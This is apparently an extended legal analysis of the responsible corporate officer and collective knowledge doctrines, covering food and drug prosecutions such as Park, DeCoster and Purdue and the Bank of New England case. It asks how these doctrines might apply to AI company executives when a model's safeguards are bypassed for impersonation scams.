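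Small penalties were part of the justification for strict liability from early on. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* by Dornan, Keisler, Green and colleagues (2017), which asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Dotterweich* and *Park*, cites an English case from 1866. The court held the owner of a slate quarry guilty of a nuisance because his workers had let rubbish fall into a river, although he was too old to supervise them and knew nothing about it. The judges accepted this because they regarded the case as civil "in substance".

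A practical argument supports the four premises. In 1943 another federal appeals court upheld a three-month sentence for a company president who had unknowingly shipped bad eggs. It reasoned that such offences can injure many people, and that enforcement would be difficult, perhaps impossible, if prosecutors had to prove guilty knowledge. This gives a legislature a reason to tolerate some unfairness in return for safer food, but it doesn't show that the convicted officer deserved punishment.

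### Blame and the power to prevent

An officer can have the power to prevent a violation without being at fault for failing to prevent it. A chief executive could hire good people, pay for regular inspections, read every report and still have mice in a warehouse. Justice Murphy objected in *Dotterweich* that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly assign it to someone with no evil intention or awareness of wrongdoing.

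Defenders of strict liability reply that the officer is held responsible for a personal failure to act, not for what employees did. This reply works well when a careful person would have acted, but if a careful person would have done the same as the officer, it is hard to identify any failure other than the violation itself.

Supporters of strict liability can also point out that the officer chose the position. This argument has some force for a highly paid chief executive, who accepts responsibility for other people's work as part of the job. But it supports making the officer pay for the damage better than it supports a criminal conviction, because people who take senior jobs do not agree to be convicted whenever a subordinate hides a problem from them.

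The impossibility defence removes only some of the unfairness. It protects officers who could not have prevented the violation, but not those who could have prevented it only by taking extraordinary precautions.

### Who counts as responsible

Frankfurter refused to define a responsible officer, which leaves managers unsure whether the doctrine covers them. Burger said that more than one person could be liable, so a president, a divisional head and a warehouse manager might all be guilty of the same violation. In the most important recent case, the DeCosters called the doctrine "boundless" because it could reach anyone in the chain of command with even nominal responsibility, according to Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017).

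Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Park*, complained that the jury had received no usable standard. He paraphrased its instructions as "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty." The usual reply is that prosecutors choose their cases sensibly, and Cadwalader notes that in 2017 they had to consult a specialist branch of the Department of Justice before pursuing such a case. This gives some protection against silly prosecutions, but it does not tell managers in advance what the law requires. A legislature could solve most of the problem by making companies name the officer responsible for each duty.

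### Prison for the egg producers

The strongest challenge to the premise that the penalty is small came in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. According to the lead opinion, which Dornan and colleagues attached to their petition, the company had plenty of warning. Tests of the Iowa hens and barns began to find salmonella in 2006 and found it more often over the next four years. The DeCosters had dealt with a similar problem at their Maine farms by following consultants' advice. In 2009 they hired the same consultants for Iowa and received the same advice.

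They claimed to have followed it, but the courts found that they had not fully done so. Before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought from it, and that sample was clean. It did not divert eggs from the market. Until that July, federal rules did not require it to test eggs after positive tests in the barns. An estimated 56,000 people fell ill in 2010. Stempel, writing for Reuters, reports that health officials linked 1,939 illnesses to the outbreak.

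In August, FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas. Manure was piled to the rafters of one building and had pushed out a screen, which let rodents in. The eggs tested positive at about 39 times the national rate. Investigators also learned that the company had falsified safety records, put false dates on eggs and bribed an inspector. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour and paid a $6.79 million fine.

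The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to misdemeanours, as responsible officers. The prosecution accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. The DeCosters admitted that they had enough authority to detect and stop the sales, and agreed that the judge could decide any further facts on the balance of probabilities. The judge concluded that neither was a "mere unaware corporate executive". He fined each man $100,000 and sent him to prison for three months.

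The DeCosters appealed only against their prison sentences, relying on cases in which courts had refused to allow imprisonment for someone else's offence. In one, Georgia's highest court overturned the prison sentence of a licence holder who did not know that his employee had sold alcohol to a minor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* describes a supporting brief, which argued that prison for a strict liability offence violates due process even though the Supreme Court has allowed fines. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2017) acknowledges that the government's lawyer in *Park* had told the Court that a prison sentence might raise "more serious due process problems".

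### Three judges and the meaning of *Park*

The appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but the three judges disagreed about what the doctrine requires.

Judge Diana Murphy, who wrote the lead opinion, held that the DeCosters were liable "for negligently failing to prevent the salmonella outbreak" because they knew or should have known about the conditions, the risk and the remedies. She also held that prison would be constitutional even without a guilty state of mind, because three months was a short sentence, a misdemeanour conviction did not gravely damage a person's reputation, and Congress had meant to dispense with intent. If she was right that prison required no guilty state of mind, she did not need to find negligence.

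Judge Gruender supported the result only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He thought that imprisoning officers for other people's violations "would raise serious due process concerns". According to the Department of Justice's summary of his opinion, he read *Park* as requiring negligence before a judge can send an officer to prison. The lawyers Fleder and Thomas (2016) read his opinion similarly in *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?*. But he accepted that an officer could be imprisoned for "strict liability stemming from his own conduct", in a line quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*.

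Judge Beam dissented because he thought due process forbids prison without "some measure of a guilty mind", and he found no proof of one, perhaps not even of negligence. His doubt about negligence is hard to accept given the years of positive tests.

In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), two Eighth Circuit judges agreed that the DeCosters were negligent, but only Murphy clearly held that *Park* allows prison for an officer who was not negligent. The decision is therefore weak support for jailing a blameless executive. The full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, although three judges wanted to, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take it in May 2017.

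The disagreement goes back to *Park*. Burger wrote that a responsible relationship to a violation implies "some measure of blameworthiness" and that the Act requires the highest standard of care. Stewart called this "the language of negligence" and agreed with it. Yet Burger refused to require proof of wrongful action and noted that in 1948 Congress had considered limiting the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations but dropped the idea. That history is evidence against requiring gross negligence, but weaker evidence on whether the crime requires ordinary negligence.

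A negligence rule would acquit an officer who took reasonable care but could have prevented the violation with some further effort, whereas a strict rule would convict. Dotterweich perhaps fit that description, but Park and the DeCosters did not fit it very well, because all three had received warnings. The doctrine is best described as strict liability with a narrow defence, although the leading modern cases have applied it to people who looked careless anyway.

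If prison requires negligence, the government has to prove it. Faegre Drinker's *Trump Administration Stands Firm on Prison Time for Strict Liability Offenses* objects that the government can convict an officer without proving fault and then establish negligence at sentencing, where the burden of proof is lower and the rules of evidence do not apply. Debold (2016) raises the related right to have a jury decide any fact that increases the maximum penalty. On Murphy's view, the maximum is a year in prison with or without negligence, so that right is not affected. On Gruender's view, an officer who was not negligent can only be fined, so a jury should normally decide whether the officer was negligent. The DeCosters had given up this argument, so their case did not settle it.

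The conviction may also harm an officer more than the fine. *DeCoster v. United States*, from the US association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), summarises a brief arguing that such convictions have serious collateral consequences and that officers can hardly defend themselves. A conviction with a $250 fine is a severe penalty if it also bars the officer from working in the industry.

### What an AI company would have to violate

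The doctrine requires an underlying violation, and for AI the legislature would have to create one. If it banned the release of any model that someone later uses to commit a crime, the developer of any popular chatbot would be in violation almost immediately. Executives across the industry would then be guilty, and prosecutors would simply choose which ones to charge. Food law differs because the violation does not depend on later events. Quality Egg's eggs were adulterated before anyone cooked them, and the charges against Park did not depend on anyone falling ill.

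A second possibility is a standard for the model itself, such as a maximum failure rate for its safeguards against impersonation scams. Food law has long tolerated some defects. The FDA generally acts against peanut butter once it averages 30 or more insect fragments per 100 grams, although it can still act against a dirty factory whose product is below that level. An AI model's failure rate, however, depends on who tests it. The safeguards might fail 1% of the time on a regulator's fixed list of requests and nearly every time against a fraudster who has found a new way around them.

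A duty to take specific precautions, such as repairing a known bypass by a deadline, is more workable, and *Park* is a good precedent for it. The charge was that Acme had kept food in a building accessible to rodents, so the prosecution had to prove the condition of the warehouse and did not have to prove that Park was responsible for what the rodents did. An unrepaired bypass would be equivalent to the gaps that inspectors found under the warehouse doors.

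The 1938 Act also exempted a distributor from the ordinary penalties if it had in good faith obtained a signed guarantee from its supplier. Legislators could give similar protection to a small company that builds a customer-service tool on someone else's model, because its executives have little power over the model's training.

### Can an executive prevent misuse?

The premise that the public cannot protect itself fits AI fairly well. People who receive a scam message may never have used the model that wrote it, and they cannot inspect its safeguards. They are a little less helpless than someone eating a contaminated egg, because they can ignore the message and their bank may stop the payment, but these protections fail often enough for the premise to hold.

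The premise that the officer can prevent the harm is more doubtful. Unlike salmonella on a farm, scammers deliberately work around new precautions, sharing bypasses and trying another wording when one stops working. A chief executive cannot identify every dishonest user, but can delay a release, pay for more testing, require staff to pass on reports of abuse and, if the model runs on the company's own servers, withdraw it. The premise therefore holds if the statute covers those decisions, but not if it covers everything users do.

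The chief executive of an AI company has also chosen the job and its risks, at least as clearly as Park did. The choice is less clear for officers below the chief executive. A head of safety may have formal authority to recommend a delay but no power to impose one, and it would be perverse to convict that person but not the executives who overruled the recommendation. Under *Park*, authority has to include the power to prevent or correct the violation, so a purely advisory role should not be enough for liability.

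The traditional justification for convicting officers without proof of a guilty mind is that the penalties are small. That premise may be the hardest to preserve, because legislators would be under pressure to threaten executives with years in prison if a model helped to cause many deaths. Legislators could keep strict liability for modest fines and require at least negligence for prison, which would also settle the dispute in *DeCoster*.

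### Impossibility when no safeguard is perfect

AI executives would often want to argue that no known method stops every bypass. This might well be true, but courts have interpreted the impossibility defence narrowly. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), an officer of a food company blamed a mouse infestation partly on a neighbour who had ploughed a field and driven the mice into the warehouse. The court thought he should have foreseen this. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds had got into stored food, and the defendants eventually built a large wire cage to keep them out. The court saw no reason why they could not have built it earlier.

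By analogy, an AI executive could not rely merely on the fact that scammers misused the model, since that misuse is foreseeable, or on a safeguard that the company could have installed sooner. A convincing defence would need evidence about a particular bypass, for instance that nobody had discovered it before the fraud, that the company's engineers had tried the available fixes and they had failed, or that the company could not recall a model whose weights it had already published.

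A prosecutor could answer that preventing misuse is never impossible, because the company can always decide not to release the model. Food companies face the same argument. Quality Egg could have sent its suspect eggs for pasteurisation, and Acme could have emptied its warehouse. The argument is fair against them because other companies sell clean food. If no developer can make a general-purpose model that resists every bypass, the argument amounts to a ban on releasing such models. A legislature might want that ban, but it should enact it openly rather than leave a jury to impose it by rejecting the impossibility defence.

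A duty with a deadline avoids most of this trouble, because it is usually possible to install a finished repair or temporarily switch off a feature, even though perfect safeguards may be impossible.

### The chief executive in the scam example

In the impersonation-scam example, suppose a statute required companies to close a bypass within seven days of recording it or take the model down, and the analyst had logged the scammers' method two weeks before the fraud. The doctrine could then make the chief executive guilty of a regulatory offence, though not of the fraud.

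The company then violated the statute a week before the pensioners lost any money. The chief executive had the authority to order the repair or postpone the release, and did neither. A fix was ready, so the violation could have been prevented. On the strict reading of *Park*, the chief executive is guilty even though the one-page summary omitted the bypass. The product lead, who had the power to install the fix but postponed it, is probably guilty too. The evaluator and the analyst are not guilty, because they could only report what they had found.

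On the negligence reading, the summary is important evidence for the defence because it rated the remaining risk as acceptable. The prosecution would have to show that a careful chief executive would not have relied on it. Evidence that an earlier model had a similar bypass would help the prosecution, as the Philadelphia letter did in *Park*. So would proof that the chief executive had never required reports of live abuse to reach the person approving a release, because the duty in *Park* is mainly to set up a system that works.

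A modest fine would be defensible without proof that the chief executive had been careless, provided the statute had clearly stated that chief executives were responsible for the deadline. A prison sentence would be defensible only if the prosecution proved that carelessness to a jury.

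## How often officers have been prosecuted without proof of fault

Prosecutors have seldom used the responsible officer doctrine against executives who knew nothing about a violation. In most of the known cases since 2000, they alleged that the executive knew about the wrongdoing or took part in it.

### Counting the cases

The most careful count covers drugs and medical devices. Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched a legal database for cases and court filings that cited *Park* or the relevant parts of the 1938 Act. They also checked Justice Department press releases, industry newsletters and legal articles. They included executives whom federal prosecutors had charged with a misdemeanour because of their position, or against whom prosecutors had expressly relied on the doctrine.

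They found 13 executives at six companies in about 22 years. Three of the companies made opioids, two made medical devices and one was a pharmacy. Eleven of the executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Jail terms ranged from nothing to nine months, and fines and forfeitures from nothing to $19 million. In ten of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was complicit or personally involved. The other three executives worked for Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin. Of the 16 largest drug-industry settlements under the Act between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's led to convictions of executives under the doctrine.

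Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues (2018), defence lawyers for drug and device companies, had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier. In *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*, they reviewed ten years of prosecutions across FDA-regulated industries and found that the government had mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew about the violations, and sometimes took part in them. They want tighter limits on the doctrine, whereas Daval and colleagues want more prosecutions, so the agreement between the two groups about the facts makes the finding more credible.

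The figure of 13 is probably a little low. The 2018 review includes Gary Osborn, a pharmacy owner convicted in 2012 after his company sold painkillers of the wrong strength and three patients died. He does not seem to be among the 13, because the only pharmacy case in that count involved an unauthorised prescription. A search of public records also cannot find executives who pleaded guilty to something else after prosecutors threatened them privately.

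Food cases are rare too. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by Bill Marler, a lawyer for food poisoning victims, lists cases from one over fake apple juice in the late 1980s to one involving a cheese company in 2026. Twelve people went to prison in those cases, mostly for fraud or other deliberate wrongdoing. Only the DeCosters, who were egg producers, went to prison purely as responsible officers.

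### The Purdue executives

In 2007 Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty to fraudulently misbranding OxyContin, a felony. Three of its executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible officers. Prosecutors did not allege that the three knew about the company's misleading claims, and the charging documents recorded that the executives did not acknowledge knowing about them. The US attorney in charge of the case later told a Senate committee that these were the right charges for the evidence he had. The executives paid a combined $34.5 million and avoided prison.

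According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007), until this case the FDA had applied the doctrine only to managers who had received a warning or otherwise knew about a violation and failed to act.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the main federal health programmes, later imposed a more damaging penalty by excluding all three men from those programmes for 12 years. An exclusion that long can end a career in the drug industry, because so many of the industry's customers depend on federal money. The executives challenged their exclusion in *Friedman v. Sebelius*, which Ginsburg, Sentelle and Williams (2012) decided in the federal appeals court in Washington.

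The law allowed HHS to exclude people for certain misdemeanours relating to fraud. The executives' offence did not require fraud, but the court held that HHS could exclude someone "if the conduct underlying the conviction is factually related to fraud", according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Former Purdue Pharma Executives Who Pleaded Guilty*. The company's fraud therefore counted against officers whom nobody had shown to be dishonest. However, the court found the choice of a 12-year ban arbitrary and capricious and sent the case back, according to Fleder's *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (2012).

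*Friedman* is a problem for the argument that the doctrine is acceptable because its penalties are small. The conviction exposed the executives to a ban that could last much longer than any prison term, and an agency imposed it without having to prove that they had acted dishonestly.

### Synthes and KV Pharmaceutical

Synthes, a medical device company, tested a bone cement on spinal surgery patients without the required approval. The government said three patients died, although Daval and colleagues count two deaths. Prosecutors alleged that four executives knew the trials were unauthorised and dangerous to patients.

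The four pleaded guilty to misdemeanours without admitting that they had knowingly broken the law. Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing ‘Responsible Corporate Officer’ Strict Liability* (2011) noted, when three of them were sentenced, that this did not keep them out of prison. All four eventually received sentences of between five and nine months. The judge who gave one of them nine months called the wrongdoing "extreme" and "without parallel".

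Strict liability made this deal possible. The executives avoided the risk of a felony conviction, and prosecutors avoided what they called "the time, expense and risk of trial". But the executives went to prison largely because of what they allegedly knew, and no jury had to decide whether they knew it.

The second company, KV Pharmaceutical, made morphine tablets that were too big and therefore too strong. Its chief executive, Marc Hermelin, pleaded guilty in 2011 to misdemeanour misbranding as a responsible officer and agreed to pay $1.9 million in fines and forfeiture. Daval and colleagues write that the government accused him of knowingly distributing the tablets, but Bentivoglio and colleagues write that the government did not allege he knew about their size when they left the factory. It alleged that once the company had discovered the problem, he told employees to put as little as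 possible in writing and tried to take over the quality control team's role. The company also had an earlier conviction.

The second account is probably more accurate, because it follows the charging document closely. If so, prosecutors were using the doctrine against a manager who, they said, had shown little respect for the rules. On this account, Hermelin had not knowingly sold dangerous tablets, but he was not an innocent executive surprised by a subordinate's mistake either.

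### Other officers and what they allegedly knew

Most of the other cases also involved some alleged knowledge, as the 2018 review, Daval and colleagues and the Marler Blog describe them.

| Officers | What prosecutors said they knew or did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Osborn, pharmacy owner (2012) | He was responsible for procedures, equipment and training; they did not allege that he knew of any problem | Five years' probation with brief home confinement, and $100,000 |
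| Eric and Ryan Jensen, melon farmers (2013) | They knew the farm lacked an essential precaution, but not that the melons were contaminated | Five years' probation each, with six months' home detention |
| Two Acclarent executives (2016) | They promoted a sinus device for an unapproved use | Acquittal on felonies, conviction on ten misdemeanours, no jail |
| Two Indivior executives (2020) | Emails suggested some awareness of false safety claims about an opioid treatment | Guilty pleas; the former chief executive went to jail |
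| Paul Kruse, ice cream company president (2023) | He concealed what the company knew about contamination | Misdemeanour plea after a mistrial on felonies, and a $100,000 fine |

Marler calls the Jensen case the purest use of the doctrine on his list, but the brothers admitted knowing about a danger sign. Thirty-three people died after eating their cantaloupes, yet the prosecution recommended probation because the brothers were "at worst negligent or reckless". Osborn's case is a better example of liability by position alone. His prosecutors still asked for prison, citing bad inspections and a long history of problems at the pharmacy, but the judge chose probation.

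Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains that cases often include evidence of knowledge even when the offence does not require it, because prosecutors usually begin with considerable evidence of intent. When that evidence has weaknesses, the misdemeanour gives both sides a compromise. In Kruse's case, ten of the 12 jurors had wanted to acquit him of the felonies, but prosecutors could still obtain a conviction for an offence that required no intent.

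### How the FDA chooses cases

The FDA recommends cases, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute them. In 2010, after a government report criticised the FDA's record on criminal enforcement, the FDA's commissioner told a senator that the agency would make more use of misdemeanour prosecutions. Early in 2011, the agency published its criteria for selecting cases.

Walsh (2011), in *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria*, sets them out. The FDA considers the officer's position and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and then seven further factors:

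1. whether the violation harmed the public or could have done so;
2. whether it was obvious;
3. whether it was part of a pattern of illegal behaviour or followed warnings that the company ignored;
4. whether it was widespread;
5. whether it was serious;
6. how well the law and the facts support a prosecution;
7. whether a prosecution would be a prudent use of the agency's resources.

The officer's knowledge and participation may also be relevant, but the guidelines say that they are "not a prerequisite".

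Walsh, a defence lawyer, objected that the list does not constrain anything. The FDA stated that the criteria did not bind it and that it could refer a case even if some were not met. Walsh added that the same considerations would apply to almost any decision to prosecute, and that the Justice Department made the final decision anyway.

She is right that an executive could not rely on the criteria in court. But an officer who meets the second or third factor, by overlooking an obvious violation or ignoring a warning, has usually been careless. If the FDA follows its own list, it will mostly select cases that would also satisfy the negligence reading of *Park*.

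### Should there be more prosecutions?

Daval and colleagues think the government uses far too little of its power. They argue that requiring some participation limits the doctrine to cases in which prosecutors could probably have proved intent anyway, and excludes the negligent supervision the doctrine was supposed to punish. They think fining companies is not an adequate substitute, because the profits from illegally promoting a drug nearly always far exceed the fine.

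They also doubt that the mere threat of prosecution deters enough misconduct, since serious violations remain common. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many violations there would have been without the threat.

*No Walk in the Park* (Wasserstein and Ellison, 2022) replies that the government should not bring such a case "just because it can". Wasserstein and Ellison accept that punishing a company makes sense if it lacks the staff and systems to keep its products safe, but they object to punishing individuals who were unaware of the violation and had no part in it. They also point out that anyone who personally violates the Act is guilty of the misdemeanour, with or without the responsible officer doctrine. Several of the 13 cases may therefore provide little evidence about the doctrine, as Daval and colleagues acknowledge.

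The case for more prosecutions is persuasive when officers ignored warnings, but much less so when they ran a good system and were deceived. Prosecutors could reduce the disagreement by publishing a clear standard, which people on both sides have requested. Bentivoglio and colleagues want written rules, notice before an indictment and a right of internal appeal. Marler, who wants many more food prosecutions, also wants the Justice Department to publish its charging guidelines. He reports that the department's manual once had a section on responsible officers but now mainly covers when prosecutors should consult Washington.

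### The 2025 order against strict liability

Federal policy has since moved towards fewer prosecutions. *Executive Order 14294*, which President Trump signed on 9 May 2025, describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored". It directs agencies to consider civil penalties instead, and prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), the order revived and expanded a policy from the end of Trump's first term that President Biden had revoked.

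Read literally, the order's specific restrictions do not apply to the misdemeanour in *Park*. They cover a "criminal regulatory offense", which the order defines as a federal regulation enforceable by a criminal penalty, and the *Park* misdemeanour comes from a statute. But the order's general statement about strict liability has no such limit, and an agency could easily treat it as a reason to avoid cases like *Park*. The order also exempts regulations on immigration, national security and defence.

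Each agency had a year to list its criminal regulatory offences. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), dated 28 April, lists 62 and explains that there are so few because the department mostly enforces crimes that Congress has written into statutes. It also repeats the department's policy that prosecutors deciding whether to prosecute a regulatory offence should consider, among other things, the harm or risk, the defendant's possible gain, any specialised knowledge or licence the defendant held, and evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

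The policy's language is milder than the order's, because it treats knowledge as one factor among several. Expertise is one of the factors, so an executive in a technical industry might even do badly under the policy.

Ten days later, HHS (2026) went further in its own report. It listed 14 FDA offences, seven of them strict liability, and promised to "evaluate alternatives to strict liability criminal enforcement" where appropriate. This could matter more to food and drug executives than anything in the Justice Department's report, because most of these cases begin with the FDA.

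### Prosecutions since the order

Prosecutors still charge companies with the strict liability misdemeanour. Abuelito Cheese, a New Jersey company, pleaded guilty to it in May 2026 over a listeria outbreak that hospitalised at least 13 people and killed one. No individual appears in Marler's account of the case.

Since the order, prosecutors have alleged intent against most of the individuals they have pursued. The Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA* reports that a former executive of ExThera, which makes a blood filter used on cancer patients, agreed to plead guilty to withholding reports from the FDA with intent to defraud and mislead it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) describes a doctor who bought at least 500 recalled breathing machines, allegedly had his staff remove the defective foam, and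 gave the machines to patients. He also pleaded guilty to an offence of intent. Environmental cases look similar. The law firm Reed Smith reports that in May 2026 a grand jury indicted two people who had allegedly moved the illegal burning of waste to weekends and holidays to avoid inspectors.

The case closest to a traditional responsible officer prosecution is Gary Becker's. He owned and operated ScriptSourcing, which offered employers cheap prescription drugs from abroad. In October 2026 he pleaded guilty to causing the shipment of misbranded drugs, according to the Department of Justice's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026). The company admitted conspiring to defraud the United States. Becker ran a business whose central product was illegal, so he was hardly a distant executive convicted for a subordinate's mistake.

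No clear case of liability by position alone has emerged since the order. Mary Ann Bliesner, the former president of a juice company, was one of the last officers to plead guilty to the misdemeanour before the order, in December 2024 (Department of Justice's *Fruit Juice Manufacturing Company and its Former President Plead Guilty* (2024)). But a gap of 19 months proves little, because prosecutors had charged drug and device executives at only six companies in 22 years.

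The decision not to charge Abbott, a manufacturer of infant formula, is better evidence that policy has changed. Four babies who had drunk its formula fell ill and two died. Prosecutors spent years on the case and considered a misdemeanour charge, as well as charges against at least one individual, before senior officials closed it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited by Marler (2026) in *Publisher’s Platform*. A spokeswoman said the department "does not believe in regulation by prosecution".

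On 30 September 2025 the department also dissolved the Consumer Protection Branch, the specialist branch that supervised these cases. The branch had about 215 staff, and the department moved 23 of its prosecutors to a new health and safety unit. Ropes & Gray expect that local prosecutors with less experience of food and drug law may take on more of the work, and that staff cuts at the FDA may reduce its capacity to inspect.

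### What this record implies for AI

If prosecutors treated an AI statute as they have treated food and drug law, the chief executive in the impersonation-scam example would probably not face charges, because neither staff nor a regulator had warned them. Prosecutors would look for an executive who had seen the analyst's log, and might offer that person a misdemeanour plea. They would therefore use the doctrine least when the important facts never reached the top of the company, which is where it seems most useful. Purdue and Osborn show that an uninformed executive would still run some risk.

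A federal agency that wrote a strict liability rule for AI companies would have to send it for White House review under the 2025 order. Congress could avoid that step by putting the offence in a statute, and the order does not bind states. Oddly, the order's national security exemption could cover a rule about helping users build weapons but not one about helping them run scams.

An AI statute would also need someone to collect the evidence. The case against Abuelito began when FDA inspectors swabbed surfaces in its factory in early 2020 and found listeria (Regulatory Oversight, *From Warning Letter to Guilty Plea*, 2026). The FDA sent a warning letter that June, eight months before the outbreak. Florida's prosecutors, by contrast, had to begin their investigation of OpenAI with subpoenas a year after the shooting. An AI inspector would need the power to test models, read abuse logs and check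 whether the company had fixed the bypasses its staff had recorded.

Even with good inspections, prosecution is slow. Abuelito pleaded guilty more than five years after the outbreak, and the peanut butter company ConAgra faced charges eight years after people fell ill. An AI developer might have replaced the model several times by then. A regulator that could order a fix within days would protect more people than a prosecution years later.

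Inspections would also change what executives know. An inspector who had read both the evaluator's report and the analyst's log could write to the chief executive about the bypass before the release. A prosecutor could then use the letter to prove that the chief executive knew, and would need strict liability much less.

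## Adding up what employees know

The collective knowledge doctrine applies to companies, not to their officers. A court that attributes an analyst's knowledge to the company does not attribute it to the chief executive. Prosecutors can therefore use the doctrine to help convict the company, but not to imprison anyone.

Without a rule like this, a company could avoid conviction by dividing up its work. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) cites a 1986 case in which the judges worried about firms that prepare tax returns. If conviction required that the person who signed a false return knew it was false, a firm could have an innocent employee sign.

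### The bank and its good customer

James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time he gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash at once. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

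Wilfully failing to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but did not convict any of the individuals.

To prove that the bank acted wilfully, prosecutors had to show that it knew about the reporting duty and specifically intended to break it. The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find each. The bank knew about the duty if any employee had learned of it through the job. Jurors could also consider the bank as an institution, whose knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If Employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B a second part and C a third, then "the bank knows them all".

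On intent, the judge told the jury that the bank had acted wilfully if one of its employees had, or if its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". Jurors could look at whether the bank had told its staff about the law, checked that they were following it and responded to warnings. She did not tell them to add up the intentions of different employees.

The bank appealed, arguing that the knowledge instruction let the jury convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Judge Bownes (1987) rejected the argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* He reasoned that corporations divide knowledge into small parts, just as they divide work, and that these parts together make up the corporation's knowledge of an operation. He thought the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" for a company organised this way.

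The maximum fine was $500,000 for each felony, or $15.5 million for all 31, but Bownes noted that the actual fine was far lower. The bank also paid the Treasury a civil penalty of $31,000, or $1,000 for each missing report, according to *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act* (Zagaris, 1988).

### Did the conviction depend on the doctrine?

According to the opinion, one teller handed McDonough the whole sum on every visit, so that teller knew the amount. Some accounts of the case get this wrong. Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, writes that separate tellers each cashed some of his cheques, and Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, also says he used different tellers. In that version, nobody at the bank knew how much he had withdrawn. The judge's example of Employees A, B and C was about knowledge of the law.

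Several employees apparently knew the law too. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that the withdrawals were reportable. According to Wong, Murphy once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". An auditor had also talked with both head tellers about the bank's duty to report multiple transactions. Nyquist and colleagues therefore think the conviction really rested on respondeat superior, since one employee had both the knowledge and the intent.

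They are probably right about knowledge. If the jury believed Wong, it did not need to combine what different employees knew. Their argument is weaker on intent, because Wong described Murphy deciding not to report one withdrawal, but the jury convicted the bank over 31 withdrawals. The jury also acquitted Murphy of aiding and abetting the bank.

Bownes had to decide only whether the jury had enough evidence to find that the bank had acted wilfully, not whether Murphy had. He relied partly on testimony that employees found the withdrawals unusual, that they guessed McDonough was a bookmaker and that they suspected him of avoiding the reporting rules. The jury could have concluded that the employees showed flagrant indifference by not even asking whether the withdrawals were reportable. The leading case on collective knowledge therefore probably did not depend on the doctrine, though most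 of the 31 convictions may well have depended on the broad definition of wilfulness.

### Three different claims

In *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, Diamantis argues that courts state a modest version of the doctrine and then apply a much stronger one. Prosecutors have occasionally tried to go further still. An example from Nyquist and colleagues helps to separate these positions. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest involving a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The certificate is false, but neither employee has lied. A court could make three increasingly ambitious claims about the company:

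1. It knows every fact that one of its employees knows. It knows that it issued the certificate, and it knows about the conflict.
2. It also knows what follows from those facts together. It knows that the certificate is false, although nobody at the company has realised this.
3. The combination amounts to a guilty purpose. The company wilfully lied to the agency.

The third claim is collective intent. The other two can be called pooling and inference.

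Pooling employees' knowledge achieves very little without inference. Diamantis imagines a customer who withdraws $5,500 at one branch of a bank and $5,500 at another. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. Pooling gives the bank all three facts, but the prosecution also needs the fact that the bank had to report this customer's withdrawals. To infer this, someone has to notice that the same person made both withdrawals and add them together.

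A prosecutor therefore has to rely on inference, but an infinite number of conclusions follow from any set of facts, and no person or company draws all of them. Scholars have proposed ways to decide which conclusions should count, but the case law has no settled test.

The bank's complaint about negligence is also most persuasive here. Elliott gives the example of a tax preparation firm where an employee submits a return without knowing that it contains false information, while a colleague who does know is off sick. If a court combined what the two employees knew, the firm would have knowingly submitted a false return, although nobody had done anything wrong. The law usually treats an individual's failure to connect two facts as negligence at most. A company's failure to combine what its employees know is likewise less blameworthy than knowing, even though large companies inevitably divide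 knowledge, as Bownes said.

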